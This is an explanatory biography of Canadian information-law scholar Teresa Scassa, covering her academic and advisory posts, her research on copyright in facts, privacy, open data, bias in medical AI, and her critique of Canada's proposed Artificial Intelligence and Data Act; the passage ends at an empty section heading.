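# Teresa Scassa: Career and Work in Information Law and AI Governance

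## Who is Teresa Scassa, and what posts has Scassa held?

Teresa Scassa is a professor of law at the University of Ottawa, where she holds the Canada Research Chair in Information Law and Policy. Information law governs who may own, use, share and see information, including through intellectual property, privacy and access to public data. Scassa has published on all three areas since about 2000. Her current projects include the governance of AI in health care, privacy problems with publicly accessible data, AI regulation and the reform of Canadian data protection law, according to her University of Ottawa staff profile, *Teresa Scassa*.

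Privacy and AI are closely linked in Canadian law, which partly explains why Scassa's name comes up in debates on both. Parliament never passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a 2022 federal proposal that Scassa opposed, so regulators have had to handle complaints about AI companies under existing privacy statutes. In 2026 the privacy commissioners of Canada, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta jointly reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had violated Canadian privacy laws. Scassa argued in PolCommTech's *Privacy and AI with Teresa Scassa*, a December 2026 podcast episode, that policymakers lack urgency about updating privacy law for AI. The episode's recommended reading includes the commissioners' report. The invitation is weak evidence of Scassa's standing beyond the University of Ottawa, where the host, Elizabeth Dubois, also teaches, but more than a decade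 of appointments by governments and privacy regulators is better evidence.

Canada's main federal privacy law for the private sector is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which Parliament passed in 2000. Its core rules are a model code that a range of interested parties had already worked out together, as Scassa (2023) recounts in *Regulating AI in Canada*. Parliament gave oversight to an ombudsman, who investigates complaints and recommends remedies, and critics later said the law lacked effective enforcement. Gittens, Promislow and colleagues (2026), in *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform*, explain that the federal bill of 15 June 2026 would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. Penalties could reach 3% of a company's global revenue, according to Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy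 fines as Parliament returns*. The bill was still before Parliament in September 2026.

### Education and academic posts

Scassa first earned a BA in creative writing from Concordia University in Montreal. She then earned two law degrees at McGill University, an LL.B. and a B.C.L., and two more at the University of Michigan, an LL.M. and an S.J.D.

Scassa's two McGill degrees cover Canada's two legal traditions. The LL.B. covers the common law, which judges in the English tradition built up case by case and which applies outside Quebec. The B.C.L., or Bachelor of Civil Law, covers the civil law. Quebec's private law (contracts, property, liability for harm) rests on a civil code in the French tradition. Federal statutes have to work alongside both traditions, a problem Scassa addressed in a 2008 book chapter on Canadian trademark law, whose title includes the phrase "federal and bijural system".

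Scassa's graduate degrees from Michigan are an LL.M., which is a master's degree in law, and an S.J.D. (Doctor of Juridical Science), which is a research doctorate. Law Times' *Privacy commissioner appoints Teresa Scassa as first-ever 'scholar-in-residence'* describes the S.J.D. as the equivalent of a PhD in law, and Irwin Law's author page, *Teresa Scassa*, calls the same degree a PhD.

Scassa began her academic career at Dalhousie Law School in Halifax, Nova Scotia. According to a 2021 biography by the Council of Canadian Academies, which convenes expert panels to assess evidence for policymakers, she was a professor and associate dean at the law school, and associate director and then director of Dalhousie's Law and Technology Institute. She also co-founded and co-edited the *Canadian Journal of Law and Technology*. She moved to Ottawa in 2007, well before AI regulation became a subject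 in its own right.

At Ottawa she joined the Common Law Section of the Faculty of Law, where she is now a full professor. The university's profile *Teresa Scassa*, for its technology law centre, adds a cross-appointment to the School of Information Studies. Law Times also listed her as a member of the Geomatics and Cartographic Research Centre at Carleton University, also in Ottawa. Geomatics is the collection and mapping of geographic data.

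Scassa belongs to two University of Ottawa centres. One is the Centre for Health Law, Policy and Ethics. The other, the Centre for Law, Technology and Society, brings together faculty who work on the law, ethics and policy of technology. Her colleagues there have included Ian Kerr, who helped define the field of robotics and AI law, and Jane Bailey, who studies privacy and equality online. Its AI & Society Initiative helped fund Scassa's 2023 article on AIDA. The initiative carried the name of the Canadian bank Scotiabank when CSPC 2022, a science policy conference, listed Scassa as a participant.

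### The research chair

A Canada Research Chair is a professorship at a Canadian university that a federal programme funds for a fixed, renewable term. The university nominates a candidate, and outside reviewers assess the nomination. Three federal granting agencies run the programme: one for the social sciences and humanities, one for the natural sciences and engineering, and one for health research. Of the two tiers, Tier 2 is for researchers who look likely to lead their field, and Tier 1 is for those whose peers already regard them as world leaders. According to the University of Ottawa's notice of Scassa's renewal, a Tier 1 chair lasts seven years and can be renewed once.

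Scassa has held a Tier 1 or Tier 2 chair since moving to Ottawa in 2007. The first was a Tier 2 chair in Information Law. The University of Ottawa later announced her promotion to a Tier 1 chair in Information Law and Policy, worth $1.4 million over seven years. The announcement is undated, but the promotion most likely came between 2016, when an Algonquin College biography still used the old title, and May 2019, when a federal press release used the new one.

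The university has since renewed the Tier 1 chair, again in an undated notice. If the first seven-year term began between 2016 and 2019, the second began between 2023 and 2026 and will end between 2030 and 2033. The programme's rules allow only one renewal.

The two notices also outline the research being funded. The plan for the first Tier 1 term was about ownership and control of data. Governments and companies use laws, contracts and computer code to lay claim to data, and Scassa proposed legal frameworks that would make it easier to hold them to account. The plan for the second term has two main themes. The first is the legal infrastructure for governing both AI and data in a way that respects human rights, and the second is fair access to data and fair use of it. The plan also includes a study, spanning both themes, of the technical and legal tools for governing AI and data and how well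 they work.

### Federal advisory roles

Besides holding university posts, Scassa has served on many advisory bodies, mostly as a volunteer. Biographies tend not to distinguish these roles clearly, and some still list positions that have ended, so the dates need some care.

Scassa's earliest advisory posts were federal. In about 2014, *Teresa Scassa*, an author page on the Canadian books site 49th Shelf, listed Scassa as a current member of the federal Privacy Commissioner's External Advisory Committee. The committee gave outside advice to the commissioner, who oversees PIPEDA. By 2016, Algonquin College was describing Scassa as a past member of both that committee and the federal government's advisory panel on open government, which dealt with making government information available to the public. Open government includes open data, which is data, usually held by governments, that anyone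 may reuse.

Scassa also served on the Digital Strategy Advisory Panel of Waterfront Toronto, the public agency in charge of redeveloping the city's lakefront. The panel gave the agency outside advice on the digital side of that work while the Google affiliate Sidewalk Labs was planning a sensor-filled district there, a plan Scassa also studied as a researcher. *Ecommerce, Big Data and Consumer Protection Panel*, a speaker biography from the Windsor Law LTEC Lab, lists her as a current member. By September 2022, Law Times listed the advisory panel among her former roles.

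Scassa's best-known federal appointment is to the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence. The Government of Canada (2019) announced the fifteen-member council on 14 May 2019. Its co-chairs were Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and Foteini Agrafioti, the chief science officer of the Royal Bank of Canada. The members included Geoffrey Hinton and Richard Sutton, two other leading AI researchers, and several company heads. Scassa and Ian Kerr were the council's two law professors.

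The University of Ottawa, where both appointees worked, presented the job as keeping AI policy human-centred, and its announcement emphasized human rights, transparency and public trust. The government's release also used those terms, but the duties it listed were largely economic and diplomatic. The council was to advise on building Canada's strengths in AI, finding economic growth that benefits all Canadians, and making AI reflect Canadian values. Its one definite internal task was to set up a working group on making money from Canadian-owned AI and data analytics. It was also to support Canada in forums such as the G7 and the OECD.

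In a footnote to the 2023 article, Scassa quotes the council's mandate and notes that its members are volunteers and that the mandate "does not include providing advice on AI regulation and governance". The federal government had introduced AIDA in June 2022 without prior public consultation, which, Scassa writes, surprised many people. Officials may have consulted council members privately while preparing the bill, the government's first on AI. But Scassa, a specialist in the subject, had no formal say in it through her seat on the government's main AI advisory body.

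The footnote is part of a wider argument about what advisory bodies can do. AIDA would have allowed for a new committee to advise the minister responsible. Scassa pointed out that the bill didn't set the committee's membership or its chair's term, didn't require it to report, and let the minister decide whether to publish its advice. She also cited research on Canadian drug regulation by Ipek Eren Vural, Matthew Herder and Janice Graham, who found that the government had appointed advisory committees largely from the private sector and that these committees had helped make policy. The worry is that such a committee can appear to provide broad consultation when it does not.

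Scassa is no longer on the federal council, but it is unclear exactly when she left. In March 2025 the government announced a "refreshed membership" with two new co-chairs from industry (Government of Canada, *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence*, 2025). The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, reported that Ottawa had given the council a stronger industry focus by adding executives from the AI startups Cohere and AltaML, the retailer Canadian Tire and the consulting firm CGI. The council's mandate stayed much as it had been in 2019, while a separate group, chaired by Bengio, advises on the risks of AI. By mid-2026, *Member biographies*, published by the federal innovation and industry department (ISED), listed eleven people, but not Scassa or any other law professor.

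Some biographies still place her on the council. For example, the Government of Ontario's *Appointee Biographies* describes her as a member in connection with a provincial appointment that began on 10 March 2025, four days after the federal announcement. Someone most likely wrote that text before the change. She most likely left in the March 2025 reshuffle, but this is an inference.

### Advisory roles in Ontario and beyond

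From 2021, this work was mainly at the provincial level. That year Patricia Kosseim, who oversees Ontario's privacy and access-to-information laws as its Information and Privacy Commissioner, set up a Strategic Advisory Council. The commissioner's *IPC Strategic Advisory Council 2021-25* lists Scassa among members from policing, medicine, schools, city government and universities. They advised on four priorities: modern government, children online, law enforcement technology and digital health.

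A seat on the council carries little power. Under the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC Strategic Advisory Council Terms of Reference*, updated in November 2023, members are unpaid and the full council need meet only once a year. The commissioner hears their views, but she and her assistant commissioners make the final decisions. Members may not speak to the media about the council's work without her approval. This is a real but narrow restriction for an academic who comments on privacy law in public. The terms ran to 1 July 2025. In November 2026 the University of Ottawa still listed the seat among Scassa's current roles, so presumably the commissioner extended the council or replaced it with a similar one.

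In September 2022 the commissioner appointed Scassa the office's first scholar-in-residence, a post she held for a year while on sabbatical. She told Law Times that she hoped to give policy advice that would help the office turn its strategic priorities into outcomes.

By May 2021, Scassa was on the advisory panel for a project on AI in civil and administrative justice at the Law Commission of Ontario, a law reform body. The project examines what happens when governments, tribunals and courts use automated systems in decisions about people's rights and benefits. The commission's *Accountable AI Executive Summary* (2025) still names her, along with lawyers from the federal Department of Justice and the Ontario Human Rights Commission and a policy specialist from Legal Aid Ontario.

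Of these bodies, the AI Expert Working Group is probably the closest to rule-making. It advises the Ontario government on its Trustworthy AI Framework, a set of policies for the government's own use of AI. Since 1 December 2024, a directive in the framework has required every provincial ministry and agency to manage the risks of any AI system they want to use in a policy, programme or service, and to disclose and report their use of AI. Ontario describes itself as the first province or territory with such guardrails for the public sector. Ontario does not say which parts of the directive, if any, came from the group.

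The University of Ottawa's profiles differ on Scassa's role in the group. Its *Teresa Scassa* profile calls her the chair, while the main staff profile says only that she serves on the group. The provincial government should be a reliable source on this, and the Government of Ontario's *Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework*, written after the directive, names her as chair of a group of nine. The biography that accompanied her March 2025 appointment also calls her the chair, so she probably held the position in early 2025. It is less clear whether she still does, or whether the group is still active. The university left this role out when it named some of her current roles in November 2026, but that list was openly selective.

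The 2025 appointment was to the Ontario Health Data Council, which has advised the province's health minister on managing health data since 2021. Hospitals and researchers can learn a great deal from pooled patient records, but those records are among the most sensitive kinds of personal information, a tension common in privacy law. Scassa first took part through one of the council's working groups, whose members are listed in the Ontario Health Data Council's *Digital Society Working Group Report* (2023). The report proposed guiding principles for health data, including equity, transparency and protection against harm. Her seat on the council, which is unpaid and involves roughly monthly meetings, runs from 10 March 2025 to 9 March 2027, according to the Government of Ontario's *Ontario Health Data Council*. She is also on the board of the Health Data Research Network.

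Scassa has also received two appointments outside government. Around 2021 the Council of Canadian Academies chose Scassa to chair its expert panel on the use of AI in science and engineering. This was an unusual post for a lawyer, but the panel's questions covered the technology's risks as well as what it could discover. On 6 November 2026 the University of Ottawa announced, in *Teresa Scassa to help shape the future of global privacy*, her appointment to the Reference Panel of the Global Privacy Assembly for 2026 to 2028. The Assembly is the international forum of privacy regulators, with 130 member authorities, and the panel's fifteen outside experts advise them on law and technology.

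In 2024 Scassa won a Piccasso Award, a prize for work in privacy, in the category for academics and thought leaders.

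## How did Scassa's work move from intellectual property to data and AI?

Scassa's published work has shifted considerably since 2000, from intellectual property towards data and AI. The University of Ottawa lists 26 of her articles and chapters for 2000 to 2009. Judging by their titles, 20 are about intellectual property and four about privacy. Of the five books it lists since 2018, four are about online commerce, platforms, open data or AI. She still works on intellectual property too, and the fifth book is a casebook on the subject.

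Across her papers, Scassa seems to keep asking who gets to control information, even as her material changes. She asked this first about statutes and court decisions, then about directories, shop purchases, city sensors and patient records. She wants copyright law to leave facts free for anyone to use, but she wants privacy law to limit what companies and governments do with them.

### Free access to the law

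In *The Best Things in Law are Free?* (2000), Scassa looked at how easily Canadians could read their own laws online. Governments and courts had begun to post statutes and decisions, but on separate sites, so anyone comparing provincial laws across the country had to visit ten of them. The coverage also had gaps. Saskatchewan's government sold its statutes instead of posting them, and Manitoba's courts posted no decisions. Most sites carried a warning that their texts were not official.

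Scassa blamed three near-monopolies for the public's limited access to the law. The first was Crown copyright, the government's copyright in its own works, including legislation. A 1996 federal order let anyone copy federal laws and decisions without charge, but New Brunswick, for example, reserved all rights in its statutes. Commercial publishers held the second, with databases priced for law firms. Lawyers held the third, because many people assumed that the public should get access to the law through them. Scassa criticized a planning paper for the Federation of Law Societies of Canada that put access for lawyers first in its vision of an online law library and access for citizens fifth and last.

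She wanted a single searchable site, like those already running in Australia and at Cornell University, and she used "free" to mean both without charge and open to the widest possible public. She conceded that nobody had yet shown that the foreign sites measurably improved public legal knowledge. The Canadian version, the Canadian Legal Information Institute (CanLII), was then a pilot project. By 2015 it held nearly 1.5 million documents and had drawn nearly 10 million visits in a year, according to Slaw's *What Does It Really Mean to “Free the Law”?* (2015), whose author had just stepped down as CanLII's chief executive.

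CanLII has done well on price, but its openness is disputed. In *Introducing the A2AJ’s Canadian Legal Data*, Wallace and Rehaag (2025) complain that it restricts bulk downloads and access by software, which leaves the best new legal tools to organisations with money. They have a stake in the matter because they are presenting a rival service, but their complaint resembles Scassa's own objection to the commercial publishers in 2000.

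In the 2000 article, Scassa also warned that once anyone could search court decisions by surname, people in family disputes or other cases would lose the privacy they had when their names appeared only in books on a library shelf. The Australian and American sites had left this problem to governments and courts. Scassa gave it only a paragraph, but it is the first sign of a conflict between open information and privacy that runs through her later work.

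### Can anyone own a fact?

Copyright protects an author's expression, and courts have long held that it does not protect facts. In 2004 the Supreme Court of Canada made that rule harder to apply in *CCH Canadian*, a case legal publishers had brought against the Law Society of Upper Canada over its library's photocopying service. The court held that a work is original enough for copyright if making it took skill and judgment beyond a mechanical exercise. Hard work alone is not enough, and creativity is not necessary. The court repeated that nobody can own facts, but it did not explain what a fact is.

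Scassa took up that gap in *Original Facts*, a 2006 article in the *McGill Law Journal*. Finding a fact often takes skill and judgment too, so if these are enough for copyright, a judge could easily end up granting copyright in the fact itself. Scassa uses the term "original facts" for facts that exist because of somebody's intellectual effort.

Suppose a company lists every business in a town alphabetically, with its address. Copyright does not protect the list, because anyone would choose and order the entries that way. American and Canadian courts reached this result for telephone directories in the 1990s. If the company instead lists the addresses of the hundred best restaurants, copyright protects the selection, because it took judgment, though it should not protect any single address. But a rival who copies ninety of the addresses also copies most of the selection. If a court forbids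 the copying, it in practice gives the company control over the data.

Some Canadian judges had already gone that far. In 2001, a British Columbia judge found that a rival had infringed copyright by copying the location of a mountain trail from the map of the person who first charted it. In another case, an Alberta judge held that the data in a directory of oil and gas companies could itself be protected by copyright. Scassa called the Supreme Court's supposed middle ground in *CCH Canadian* "actually a swamp" and thought that courts might still decide both cases the same way after that ruling.

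Scassa separates three kinds of original fact: those that take real skill to discover, such as scientific results; those that are valuable because of how somebody selected or arranged them, as in a directory; and those that are not necessarily true, such as news reports or historical theories. Courts have had less trouble with science and history, perhaps because the value of open debate is easier to see there. One American court let a film draw on a writer's theory that the gangster John Dillinger had survived his reported death. The theory did not have to be true to be free for others to use. Directories are harder because the selection is the only thing the author has added.

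Much of the article is about why facts should be free, because the reason affects what information people can own. In the leading American case, *Feist* (1991), the US Supreme Court reasoned that people discover facts and do not create them. Scassa thinks this is too simple. It also allows the argument that people may own information they helped to create. She prefers the reasoning of a 1918 American case about war reporting, in which the court treated news as "the history of the day" and so as common property. On this view, facts should be free because the public needs to be able to repeat, test and argue about them, no matter how much effort went into them.

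The obvious objection is that somebody has to pay for collecting facts. The American copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg had argued that directories and similar works deserve protection even though they involve little authorship. Scassa replied that most scientists live on salaries and grants, and that directories go out of date so quickly that publishers can compete on updates and reliability. She admitted that the answer was less clear for commercial directories and gave no figures on how their publishers had fared without protection, so the economic part of her argument is weaker than the legal part.

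*Original Facts* built on two articles from 2004. In one, Scassa argued that the new Canadian test was in practice close to the American one, even if the court believed otherwise. In the other, she argued that copyright had become entangled with the law of unfair competition, especially in disputes over copied directories. The first article appeared in the *Canadian Journal of Law and Technology*, which Scassa had co-founded and co-edited. The journal has since published her work on other subjects, including the reach of national laws across borders and bias in medical AI.

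Trademark law was a large part of Scassa's work, though it fits the theme of controlling information only loosely. It restricts who may use a word, logo or other sign that shows buyers whose goods they are getting, but its main purpose is to prevent confusion between sellers. She wrote *Canadian Trademark Law* alone, and its second edition (2015) runs to 878 pages.

### Privacy and the shop tag

Scassa's first substantial privacy article, *Consumer Privacy and Radio Frequency Identification Technology*, appeared in the 2005–2006 volume of the *Ottawa Law Review*, at almost the same time as *Original Facts*. She wrote it with Chiasson and other colleagues, and the federal Privacy Commissioner's office paid for the research. The article examined the small chips that retailers were planning to put on goods in place of barcodes.

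The system has three parts. A tag holds a number, a reader picks up the number by radio, and a database connects it to other information. A barcode usually identifies a type of product, but a tag can identify one particular sweater. A reader can also pick up the tag's number through a bag or clothing, without the owner noticing.

PIPEDA, the federal privacy law for businesses, applies to information about an identifiable person. It does not cover the number on a sweater's tag while the sweater is in the stockroom, but it probably does once the shop links that number to the buyer's credit card. A tag reader at the door could then identify both the sweater and the customer the next time the customer wears it to the shop. Scassa and colleagues compared the tags to cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor.

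They were less sure how courts would treat such data. In *Tessling* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada had allowed police to measure the heat coming from a house without a warrant, partly because the heat pattern revealed little by itself. Scassa and her colleagues found this reasoning "disturbing" because it treats each piece of data separately, when the risk to privacy comes from combining them. *Tessling* was about police searches and did not interpret PIPEDA, so they raised it as a warning rather than as settled law.

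They mainly proposed guidelines specific to the technology, written early enough to influence its design. They also suggested that provincial consumer laws could require removable tags. The shop-tag article and *Original Facts* both start from the idea that a tag number or an address is trivial alone but becomes valuable in a large collection. This idea led Scassa to resist private control over the individual pieces in copyright law, and led her and her co-authors to ask for privacy controls before businesses put the pieces together.

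### Maps, open data and Sidewalk Toronto

Scassa's work on mapping brought the two subjects together. In 2009 she and Lisa Campbell published a conference paper on privacy and spatial data, meaning data tied to a place. GEOIDE, a Canadian research network for geographic information, supported Scassa's chapter *Copyright Reform and Fact-Based Works*, on the 2010 copyright bill C-32. The bill did almost nothing to settle who had rights in facts. European countries had created a separate right in databases, but Canada commissioned a study of such protection in 1998 and then dropped the idea.

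The examples in that chapter go beyond telephone directories. *USA Today* had used public records to map foreclosed homes in Denver, showing each home's address and the amount owing. Facebook was using copyright arguments to stop another company from collecting its users' personal information. In both cases, copying facts also raised questions about people's privacy. Scassa also described governments as major producers of data, on subjects from climate to population, and noted that ordinary people now had the tools to reuse it.

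She continued this work through Geothink, a research partnership led by the McGill University geographer Renee Sieber that studied how cities and residents share geographic data online. Sieber contributed to *The Future of Open Data* (2022), which Scassa edited with Pamela Robinson. Scassa had also advised the federal government on open data.

Sidewalk Toronto was a harder case because a private company would have collected data about a public place. In 2017 Sidewalk Labs won a bid to redevelop a 12-acre site on the city's waterfront. National Magazine's *Designing data trusts* describes a planned network of cameras and sensors that would have recorded traffic, cycling and energy use in private homes. The project collapsed, and *How the Law Makes Smart Cities Unaccountable* (Botero Arcila, 2025) calls it the largest smart-city project planned in North America or Europe and the most notable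 failure of its kind.

In June 2019 Sidewalk Labs proposed an Urban Data Trust to oversee the collection and sharing of what it called "urban data". In *Designing Data Governance for Data Sharing*, Scassa (2020) used the plan to study how an institution might manage data in which many people have a stake. Most rules about data place duties on whoever owns or controls it, but in a smart city, companies, several levels of government and residents may all have claims to the same data.

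Scassa therefore writes mostly about interests in data and is wary of the word "ownership". A resident may have a right to see a record without owning it. A company's control may rest on copyright, confidentiality law, contracts and physical security together. A footnote repeats the rule behind *Original Facts*: facts are in the public domain, but copyright can protect a compilation of them. Her copyright research had become part of a broader account of data governance.

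To assess the plan, Scassa used a framework by the legal scholars Brett Frischmann, Michael Madison and Katherine Strandburg for a "knowledge commons", a pool of information that a community governs together. The framework covers the pool's background, contents, members, goals, rules and results. The background was a problem from the start because Waterfront Toronto had sought the developer, and the project was not part of any wider strategy by the elected city council. In Barcelona, by contrast, the city's elected leaders had driven the smart-city work.

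While Sidewalk Labs designed its trust, critics and residents debated other ways to govern the data. People objected to the secrecy and the lack of public participation, and local start-ups feared that the company's technical standards would lock them out. Scassa concludes that this debate changed the proposal and probably influenced Waterfront Toronto's decision to reject it. She disclosed that she sat on the agency's advisory panel at the time, so she had some inside knowledge but was not a detached observer. Because the trust never opened, she could judge only its design.

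### Books on commerce, platforms and AI

Scassa's longest-running book project on technology began with *Electronic Commerce and Internet Law in Canada* (CCH Canadian, 2004). She wrote it with Michael Deturbide, a Dalhousie colleague who also worked on the shop-tag article. The 2012 edition won the 2013 Walter Owen Book Prize, according to 49th Shelf. In 2020 LexisNexis published their *Digital Commerce in Canada*, which appears to be the earlier book's successor.

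Scassa wrote *Law Beyond Borders* (2014) with three equal co-authors. It deals with when a country may apply its laws to people or events abroad, a problem the four had written about in the *Canadian Journal of Law and Technology* in 2007. She was also one of four editors of *Intellectual Property Law for the 21st Century* (2014), an interdisciplinary collection.

Scassa edited *Law and the "Sharing Economy"* (2018), a book on the regulation of online marketplaces, with Derek McKee and Finn Makela. One contributor was the labour law scholar Harry Arthurs. In her 2000 article, Scassa had quoted his warning that computers might split the legal profession between those who could afford to log on and those who could not.

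Scassa and Florian Martin-Bariteau edited *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Canada* (2021), a collection of chapters by specialists. In *AI and Health Law*, one of the chapters, Régis and Flood (2021) ask whether existing laws are adequate for medical AI. They think a clear national approach will be difficult because privacy and patient safety laws vary by province and health professions have traditionally regulated themselves.

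Scassa kept working in her older field as she took on data and AI. The International Association of Privacy Professionals dates the editions of the intellectual property casebook to 2013, 2018 and 2022. She and Graham Reynolds were general co-editors of the third, an 816-page textbook, and she was one of its six co-authors.

### Bias in medical AI

Medical AI raises a different problem from the shop tags because missing or distorted data about some patients can do as much harm as too much data about others. Henderson, Flood and Scassa (2022) examine how this could lead to discrimination in *Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Healthcare*. The journal issue is dated January 2022, but Queen's University's *Machine MD*, a project page on AI and health law, lists the article under 2021.

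Henderson and colleagues divide the causes into algorithmic bias and data bias. Algorithmic bias can begin with a developer's choices about what a system counts as success or which clues it uses. A system might use postal codes to estimate patients' wealth and, from that, their risk of heart disease. Two neighbours would then get the same score even if their medical needs were very different. Algorithmic bias can also arise when a system learns misleading connections that no developer put there.

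Data bias has two main sources. The training data may leave out part of the population, as when developers train a skin-cancer tool mostly on pictures of pale skin. Or the data may cover everyone but record unequal treatment. If doctors have tended to underdiagnose an illness in one group, their records will make that group look healthier than it is, and more records of the same kind will not fix the error.

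Some AI systems continue to learn after hospitals start using them. That can reduce bias if the patients are diverse, but a system may also improve most for the most common types of patients and improve less for others. Henderson and colleagues ask whether it is fair to use such a system, even a very helpful one, when patients who are rare in its training data would bear more of the risk.

They find Canadian law weak both before and after harm occurs. A patient who has been harmed can sue for negligence, bring a human rights complaint or, in some cases, rely on the Charter, Canada's constitutional bill of rights, but the authors judge these remedies insufficient. Developers may not fully understand how a complex system reaches its results, which must make it harder for a patient to show what went wrong. Federal regulation of medical devices can catch problems earlier, but the authors find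 gaps there too.

Henderson and colleagues argue that regulators should examine both a system and its training data before licensing it and, at a minimum, make sure doctors and patients hear about its limits. Scassa and her co-authors took much the same approach in the shop-tag article, where they wanted rules in place before the technology spread. Bradley Henderson, the lead author, was a law student and worked for Health Canada, the department that licenses medical devices. The article discloses his job and states that the department had no part in the work.

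### Current projects

Scassa's research continues along both lines. The University of Ottawa lists her projects on medical AI, AI regulation, data protection reform and health data justice, which concerns who benefits from health data and who bears the risks of its use. In 2025 she spoke about AI in the public sector and Ontario's Bill 194 at a symposium of the International Association of Privacy Professionals.

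Another project, on privacy and publicly accessible data, returns to the problem of searchable court decisions. Wallace and Rehaag want software to have bulk access to Canadian law so that the public can benefit from new tools. The same access could let a company collect the names, debts and medical details in judgments. Scassa's work on copyright and free access supports opening the records, but her work on privacy gives reasons to restrict how others use them.

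## What has Scassa argued about regulating AI?

The federal government introduced Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022, with three proposed laws. The first would have replaced PIPEDA's privacy rules, and the second would have created a tribunal to review the Privacy Commissioner's decisions. Versions of both had been in an earlier bill that died before the 2021 election. The third, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), was new.

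Most of AIDA's duties would have fallen on businesses responsible for "high-impact" AI systems. They would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm or biased results from their systems, keep records, and tell the industry minister if a system was likely to cause material harm. The minister could have ordered an audit, or ordered a business to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Businesses that broke the rules would have faced fines or prosecution.

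Scassa's fullest critique of the bill is her 2023 article in the *Canadian Bar Review*. She accepts the bill's basic method, risk regulation, but objects to how the government applied it. Risk regulation tries to prevent or reduce harm instead of compensating people afterwards. Drawing on the American legal scholar Margot Kaminski, Scassa thinks this method probably suits AI, because suing over harm from a complex system is difficult and expensive.

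### Agile regulation without a regulator

The government promised an "agile" framework in the bill's preamble. The word comes from software development, where teams release working programs early and change them in response to feedback. An agile regulator tests, measures and adjusts its methods as a technology changes. One of its tools is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a new product under the regulator's supervision. Canada's securities regulators and the British privacy regulator both run sandboxes.

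AIDA had no sandbox, and its flexibility came from leaving most of the rules to later regulations, which the cabinet or the minister could write without going back to Parliament. Scassa called the bill "almost a regulatory blank cheque". The regulations would have determined which systems counted as high-impact, how businesses should assess and reduce risks, what made harm "material", who could act as an auditor, and which violations would lead to fines.

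Scassa argues that although regulations are easier to change than statutes, that alone does not give anyone a way to learn which rules work. There was also a risk that the government would never write the regulations. Canada's 2010 anti-spam law gave people a right to sue, but the right depended on regulations that the government still had not drafted 12 years later.

Scassa put it more bluntly on a Canadian Bar Association panel in November 2023: "This is the kind of agility you have when you fall off a cliff." National Magazine's *Canada mustn't rush into legislating AI* describes the panel.

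The government's approach had some merit, though. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, five months after the bill, and Scassa has since said that AIDA was not ready for generative AI. But a detailed list of high-impact systems written in June 2022 might well have missed chatbots too. Her stronger point is that someone independent needed to be in charge of updating the rules.

AIDA would have given that job to the industry minister, whose department also supports the Canadian AI industry. The minister would have written some of the regulations and enforced all of them. The bill allowed the minister to delegate enforcement to an Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, but the commissioner would have been an official in the same department, with no security of tenure and essentially the role of assisting the minister. Other federal commissioners have their own agencies and legal powers.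 If a popular Canadian product turned out to be harmful, the people deciding whether to stop it would have worked for the department promoting it.

### Which harms would have counted?

AIDA defined harm as physical or psychological harm, property damage, or economic loss suffered by an individual. Scassa criticizes this definition for leaving out harm to groups and for favouring the kinds of harm that are easiest to measure.

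To see the difference, suppose an employer screens job applications with an AI system that learned from old records in which managers passed over members of one racial group. Five hundred people from that group and 500 equally qualified people from another apply. The system lets through 60 of the first group and 100 of the second.

A woman in the first group who would otherwise have got the job loses her wages, an economic loss to an individual that AIDA's definition of harm covers. But the system rejected 440 people in her group, and only about 40 of them would have got through at the other group's rate, so it may be impossible to tell whether she is one of the 40. The bias is obvious only in the totals, and Scassa makes the general point that some biases are easier to see in their collective effects.

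The harm to the group also goes beyond its individual members' lost wages. If many employers use similar systems, a whole community may face continued poverty, alienation and disenfranchisement. Scassa considers these harms as important as the lost job, but AIDA's definition of harm did not include them.

The bill did have a separate rule on "biased output", which took its prohibited grounds of discrimination, such as race, from the Canadian Human Rights Act. If the screening system counted as high-impact, the business responsible for it would have had to look for racial bias and reduce it, even if nobody could prove a personal loss. The minister could also have demanded its records. This partly answers Scassa's objection. However, the duty to notify the minister and the minister's power to shut a system down both depended on harm, not on biased output, so the damage to the group would not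 have triggered either one.

The federal government already applied a broader test to itself. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments that automate decisions to consider the effects on the rights, health and economic interests of communities as well as individuals. This makes it harder to argue that collective harm is too vague to regulate.

Scassa also discusses Kaminski's warning that treating discrimination as a risk can make some amount of it seem acceptable for the sake of innovation. The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI outright, while AIDA banned none.

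Other critics shared her concern about collective harm. Brenda McPhail, a privacy expert at McMaster University, testified alongside Scassa on 26 October 2023 (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2023). McPhail also objected that AIDA ignored every system below the high-impact threshold. She pointed to the Toronto police, who sort AI systems into several risk levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level and some uses banned.

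### Overlaps and gaps

AI is used in almost every industry, so a general AI law will overlap with existing laws. Someone who suffers discrimination in a federally regulated job can complain to the Canadian Human Rights Commission afterwards. AIDA would have put a different official in charge of preventing the same discrimination. Scassa suggests that the government could instead have given the commission a bigger role in prevention, since it already had the expertise.

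The bill also divided responsibility for data between the Privacy Commissioner, who would have overseen personal information, and AIDA, which covered anonymized data (data that no longer identifies anyone). The privacy part of the bill set an absolute standard for anonymization, but AIDA did not define the term. Scassa thought this would likely cause confusion and incomplete oversight. A Quebec company selling high-impact systems across Canada would also have had to follow both provincial and federal rules on anonymization.

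Some of the gaps came from the constitution. AIDA rested mainly on Parliament's power to regulate trade between provinces and with other countries, so it would not have covered a company whose AI business stayed within one province. At the bar association panel, Scassa gave the example of health care, where AI is advancing quickly but provinces control much of the activity.

The government chose other limits on AIDA's scope. The act would not have applied to federal departments, which had their own directive, or to any product, service or activity under the control of the defence minister or the heads of two security agencies. Scassa objected that the defence and security exclusion would cover even ordinary office uses of AI. The defence department had drawn press coverage in 2020 for using AI to help with hiring. The European proposal, by contrast, exempted only systems used exclusively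 for military purposes.

Scassa contrasts this patchwork with Quebec's 2021 privacy reform, which updated the rules for government and business together, with shared definitions. Even a better-drafted federal bill could not have governed AI used entirely within provincial governments, so she strongly emphasizes cooperation between Ottawa and the provinces.

### Scrap the bill or fix it?

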